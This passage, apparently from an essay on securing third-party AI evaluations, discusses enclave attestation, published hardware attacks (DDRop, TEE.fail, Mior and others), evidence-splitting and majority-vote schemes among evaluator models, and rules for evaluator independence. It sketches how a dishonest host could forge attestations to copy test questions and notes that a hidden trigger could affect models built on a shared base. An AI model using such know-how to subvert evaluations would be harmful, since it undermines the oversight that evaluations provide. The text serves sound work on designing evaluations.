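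This reasoning assumes that the cloud provider is a separate company with no particular interest in the data. In Google's double-blind pilot, AVERI was trying to keep its questions from Google, but Google had developed the model, owned the cloud and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report. Google could therefore, in principle, have signed a false report without help from Intel or Nvidia. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot's setup required more trust in Google. In the arrangement they recommend, each participant checks the chip maker's signature itself instead of relying on a central service.

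Nothing suggests that Google did so, and it would have risked a scandal to get some questions for a small model. The enclave still helped prevent accidents, such as an employee unknowingly adding logged test questions to a training set. But a higher-stakes evaluation should run on a machine that the developer doesn't own, and the evaluator should check the chip maker's signature itself.

### What a dishonest host can do alone

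Even an independent cloud provider may not need the chip maker's help to break into an enclave. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclave technology, the design relies on whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the hardware. Researchers have shown several times since 2025 what a host could do with such an attack.

| Attack | Made public | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do |
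|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, Battering RAM | 2025 | A device on the memory of an older server | Get at protected data and the keys that sign attestations |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | A device on the memory of a current server | Extract secrets, and get past Nvidia's attestation as well |
| DDRop | September 2026 | One brief visit, and control of the server's software | Read protected memory and forge attestations on Intel machines |
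| Mior | September 2026 | Control of the server's software | Read and change protected memory and forge attestations on AMD machines |
| SKYFALL | 2026 | Privileged software on the server | Recover data from protected AMD machines |

WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop all use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and the memory. Mior and SKYFALL need only software. TEE.fail's interposer only observes memory traffic. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current enclaves always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same string under the same key. If a program repeatedly writes either "pass" or "fail" to one address, an eavesdropper will see only two strings, and once they work out which one means "pass", they can read every later result. Such patterns can be enough to extract a key.

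A stolen attestation key is especially useful to an attacker, who can use it to make a program running outside any enclave look protected. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the TEE.fail attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics chips, because these rely on the enclave in the main processor. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider who physically inspected the memory could not recover the data. TEE.fail shows that this claim, which they support with documents from 2020 and 2023, is now too strong.

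In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that interferes with the memory instead of listening to it. The interposer can make the memory ignore a write, so the old data stays in place, and the processor accepts that data because it still decrypts correctly. On Intel's TDX, which protected the main processor in Google's pilot, an attacker could use this to take over the tables that control which machine may use which part of the memory.

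The attacker could then switch somebody else's protected machine into a debugging mode and copy its contents. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so at least one of five would succeed about 97% of the time. The attacker can restore the original data afterwards, so the machine's user sees no sign of tampering. This particular attack works only in TDX's default mode.

Forging an attestation works even in the stricter optional mode, and it is more worrying for an evaluator. A dishonest host could start a program that copies test questions, then replace the program's recorded hash with the hash of the software both sides had approved. The evaluator would request the hash, see that it matched and upload the questions.

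The parts for DDRop's interposer cost $159, not counting labour, and the designs are public. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, where earlier attacks could only read data. A cloud provider already controls its servers' software, and its technicians can open the cases. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering during delivery and access compelled by the authorities. A government that couldn't get an evaluator's records might therefore seek access to the data centre's servers instead.

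Some attacks do not require a visit to the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes how a cloud provider's software could disrupt the initial setup of memory protection on an AMD machine. *SKYFALL* presents an attack that recovers data left in the processor's cache, the small, fast memory on the chip.

Chip makers have mostly responded that their products do not promise to stop physical attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated its position that such attacks are out of scope. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) recommended the stricter memory mode against some of these attacks and advised customers to find out how the machines they rely on are physically protected. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for TEE.fail. However, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*,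 the company released extra protection against another physical attack in December 2025, although it considered that attack out of scope too.

The chip makers' position is reasonable for a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company and wants to keep out hackers. Guards and locked doors protect the machine, and the company has little interest in the data. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse the machines they run, so that customers can reject an attestation from a machine in an unknown place. This would help against someone who had stolen an attestation key, but not against a dishonest operator, who would be endorsing its own machines.

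For AI evaluation, the choice of host matters more than the choice of chip. The evaluator's questions are at risk if the developer hosts the enclave, and the weights are at risk if the evaluator hosts it. An independent host could steal both, but it has less reason to, and someone would have to bribe or coerce it. The developer and the evaluator could also rent a whole server, check its memory slots together, seal the case and keep a camera on it until the test ends. That would require a trip and some inconvenience, which is little compared with the value of the weights. They would still have to install the latest security updates, because a seal doesn't stop attacks like Mior.

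### Splitting up the evaluator's power

The most direct way to prevent an evaluator from handing over records is to make sure it has none, for example by having it delete its transcripts as soon as the developer's time to appeal has run out. But an evaluator without evidence can't defend its certificate after an accident. Brundage and colleagues instead advise evaluators to document their work well enough for someone else to reproduce it.

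A compromise would be to divide the evidence. The evaluator could encrypt its transcripts, give the encrypted file to the developer, and keep only the key and a hash of the file. Anyone who obtained the evaluator's records then couldn't read the transcripts without also getting the developer's file. The developer couldn't read the test questions in the file, and if it altered the file, the hash would no longer match. If the developer claimed to have lost the file, the evaluator could withdraw the certificate. The main drawback is that either side can destroy the evidence, the developer by deleting the file or the evaluator by losing the key. The evaluator's staff would also still remember what they saw.

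Another option is to assign hosting, inspection and certification to different organisations. The host would run the machine, the inspector would study the model, and the certifier would check the inspector's methods and results before signing. A developer that wanted a false certificate would have to corrupt the inspector and also get the result past the certifier. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* includes three ways to deploy its enclave that distribute trust differently, so that more developers might agree to take part.

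But the certifier may sign whatever it receives, because it hasn't seen the model. Each organisation may also assume that another has done the checking. Brundage and colleagues want a lead evaluator to take responsibility for the whole job, even when other firms do parts of it. The extra contracts would also take time, and legal work was already one of the main delays in Google's pilot.

A designer could also require several evaluators to agree before anything comes out. One commenter on the auditor-in-a-box design suggested running five AI models in the enclave, each from a different evaluation start-up in a different country, and releasing only what at least three of them supported. To smuggle out a secret, three of the five would have to be working together. If each model independently had a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were would be

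10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single model. Requiring all five to agree would be safer still against leaks, but a single faulty model could then block every result.

These figures depend on the models being independent. If all five start-ups had built on the same open model, one hidden trigger might work on all of them. A developer or regulator would therefore need to know where each model came from. Preparing and checking five models also takes more work than one.

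The rule works in an enclave because the models can't communicate with the outside in any other way. It would not work for five teams of people who had all seen the weights, since any one person could leak a secret without a vote. If each team had a 10% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Five basic evaluations would also cost $1.5 million to $3 million at Brundage and colleagues' rates. When people have to do the work, it is therefore better for one team to inspect the model and for the others to check that team's reasoning from redacted evidence. Several evaluators can still share the power to sign the certificate.

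### Rules to keep evaluators independent

None of these technical measures would stop an evaluator from going easy on a client. Brundage and colleagues propose rules to prevent this, many of which come from financial auditing. Several of these researchers work for evaluators, which would get more business if evaluation became routine, but the rules would also restrict those evaluators.

Evaluators would have to publish their financial ties to developers. The lead evaluator could not directly own shares in the company being evaluated, and the rest of the team would have to disclose any shares they held. Payment could not depend on the result. Other fields treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15% of a firm's annual fees. That limit would be hard to copy in AI because an evaluator paid equally by four developers would get 25% of its income from each. It would need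 seven equal clients to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of work.

Developers and evaluators now negotiate a separate contract for each evaluation and keep most of it confidential. Standard terms would make it harder for a developer to pick whichever evaluator demanded the least access. A public registry that listed every evaluation when it started could also stop developers from quietly abandoning one that was going badly and starting again with another evaluator.

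Cooling-off periods would require staff to wait before moving in either direction between an evaluator and a developer it assesses. This would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also shrink an already small pool of experts. If a long wait proved too restrictive, Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks on an evaluation but not lead it.

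A non-profit oversight body with government backing would set standards for evaluators, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those that failed to meet the standards. It could have a second evaluator repeat an evaluation with the same access, which is probably the best way to catch a false certificate, but the second evaluator would learn the same secrets. The oversight body could also come under the industry's influence. Brundage and colleagues would therefore give it several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside AI and the evaluation business.

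The main worry is that evaluators who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may start to approve everything. Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could fund them instead, and Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026. In December, Stan reported an agreement under which AI companies will hire their own evaluators, which seems to be a step in the other direction.

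The evidence from financial auditing is mixed. Brundage and colleagues cite research that found audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign the findings personally. Other work suggests that publishing the terms of an audit may help when the client pays for it. Brundage and colleagues also think that conflict-of-interest registers and cooling-off periods reduce bias. Both are standard in finance, but that mainly shows that firms can tolerate them. There is little evidence on other ways of paying auditors.

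The American body that oversees auditors is a less encouraging example. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, yet Brundage and colleagues write that financial auditing had become rubber-stamping before the 2008 financial crisis. If they are right, an oversight body is not enough when the company being audited still chooses and pays the auditor. An AI evaluator could adopt personal signatures and published terms now, since both are cheap and some evidence supports them, but changing who pays would probably do more to prevent collusion.

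### Employees who talk to evaluators

Rules for evaluators barely cover the developer's employees, who are often an evaluator's best source of information. A developer needs to be able to discipline an employee who gives secrets to an outsider without permission, even if the outsider is an evaluator. But if employees believe that a frank conversation with an evaluator could get them fired, the evaluator will hear only what the developer wants it to hear. The developer would then have much of the influence it could get by corrupting the evaluator, even if the evaluator is honest.

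The contract for an evaluation can make employees less afraid to talk. It should name the employees who may speak to the evaluator, list the subjects they may discuss and provide a secure channel. If the developer wants to punish one of them for something said through that channel, somebody outside the company should first decide whether the employee broke the rules. The developer should also have to tell the evaluator whenever it dismisses one of these employees, so the evaluator can ask why and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, say so in its report.
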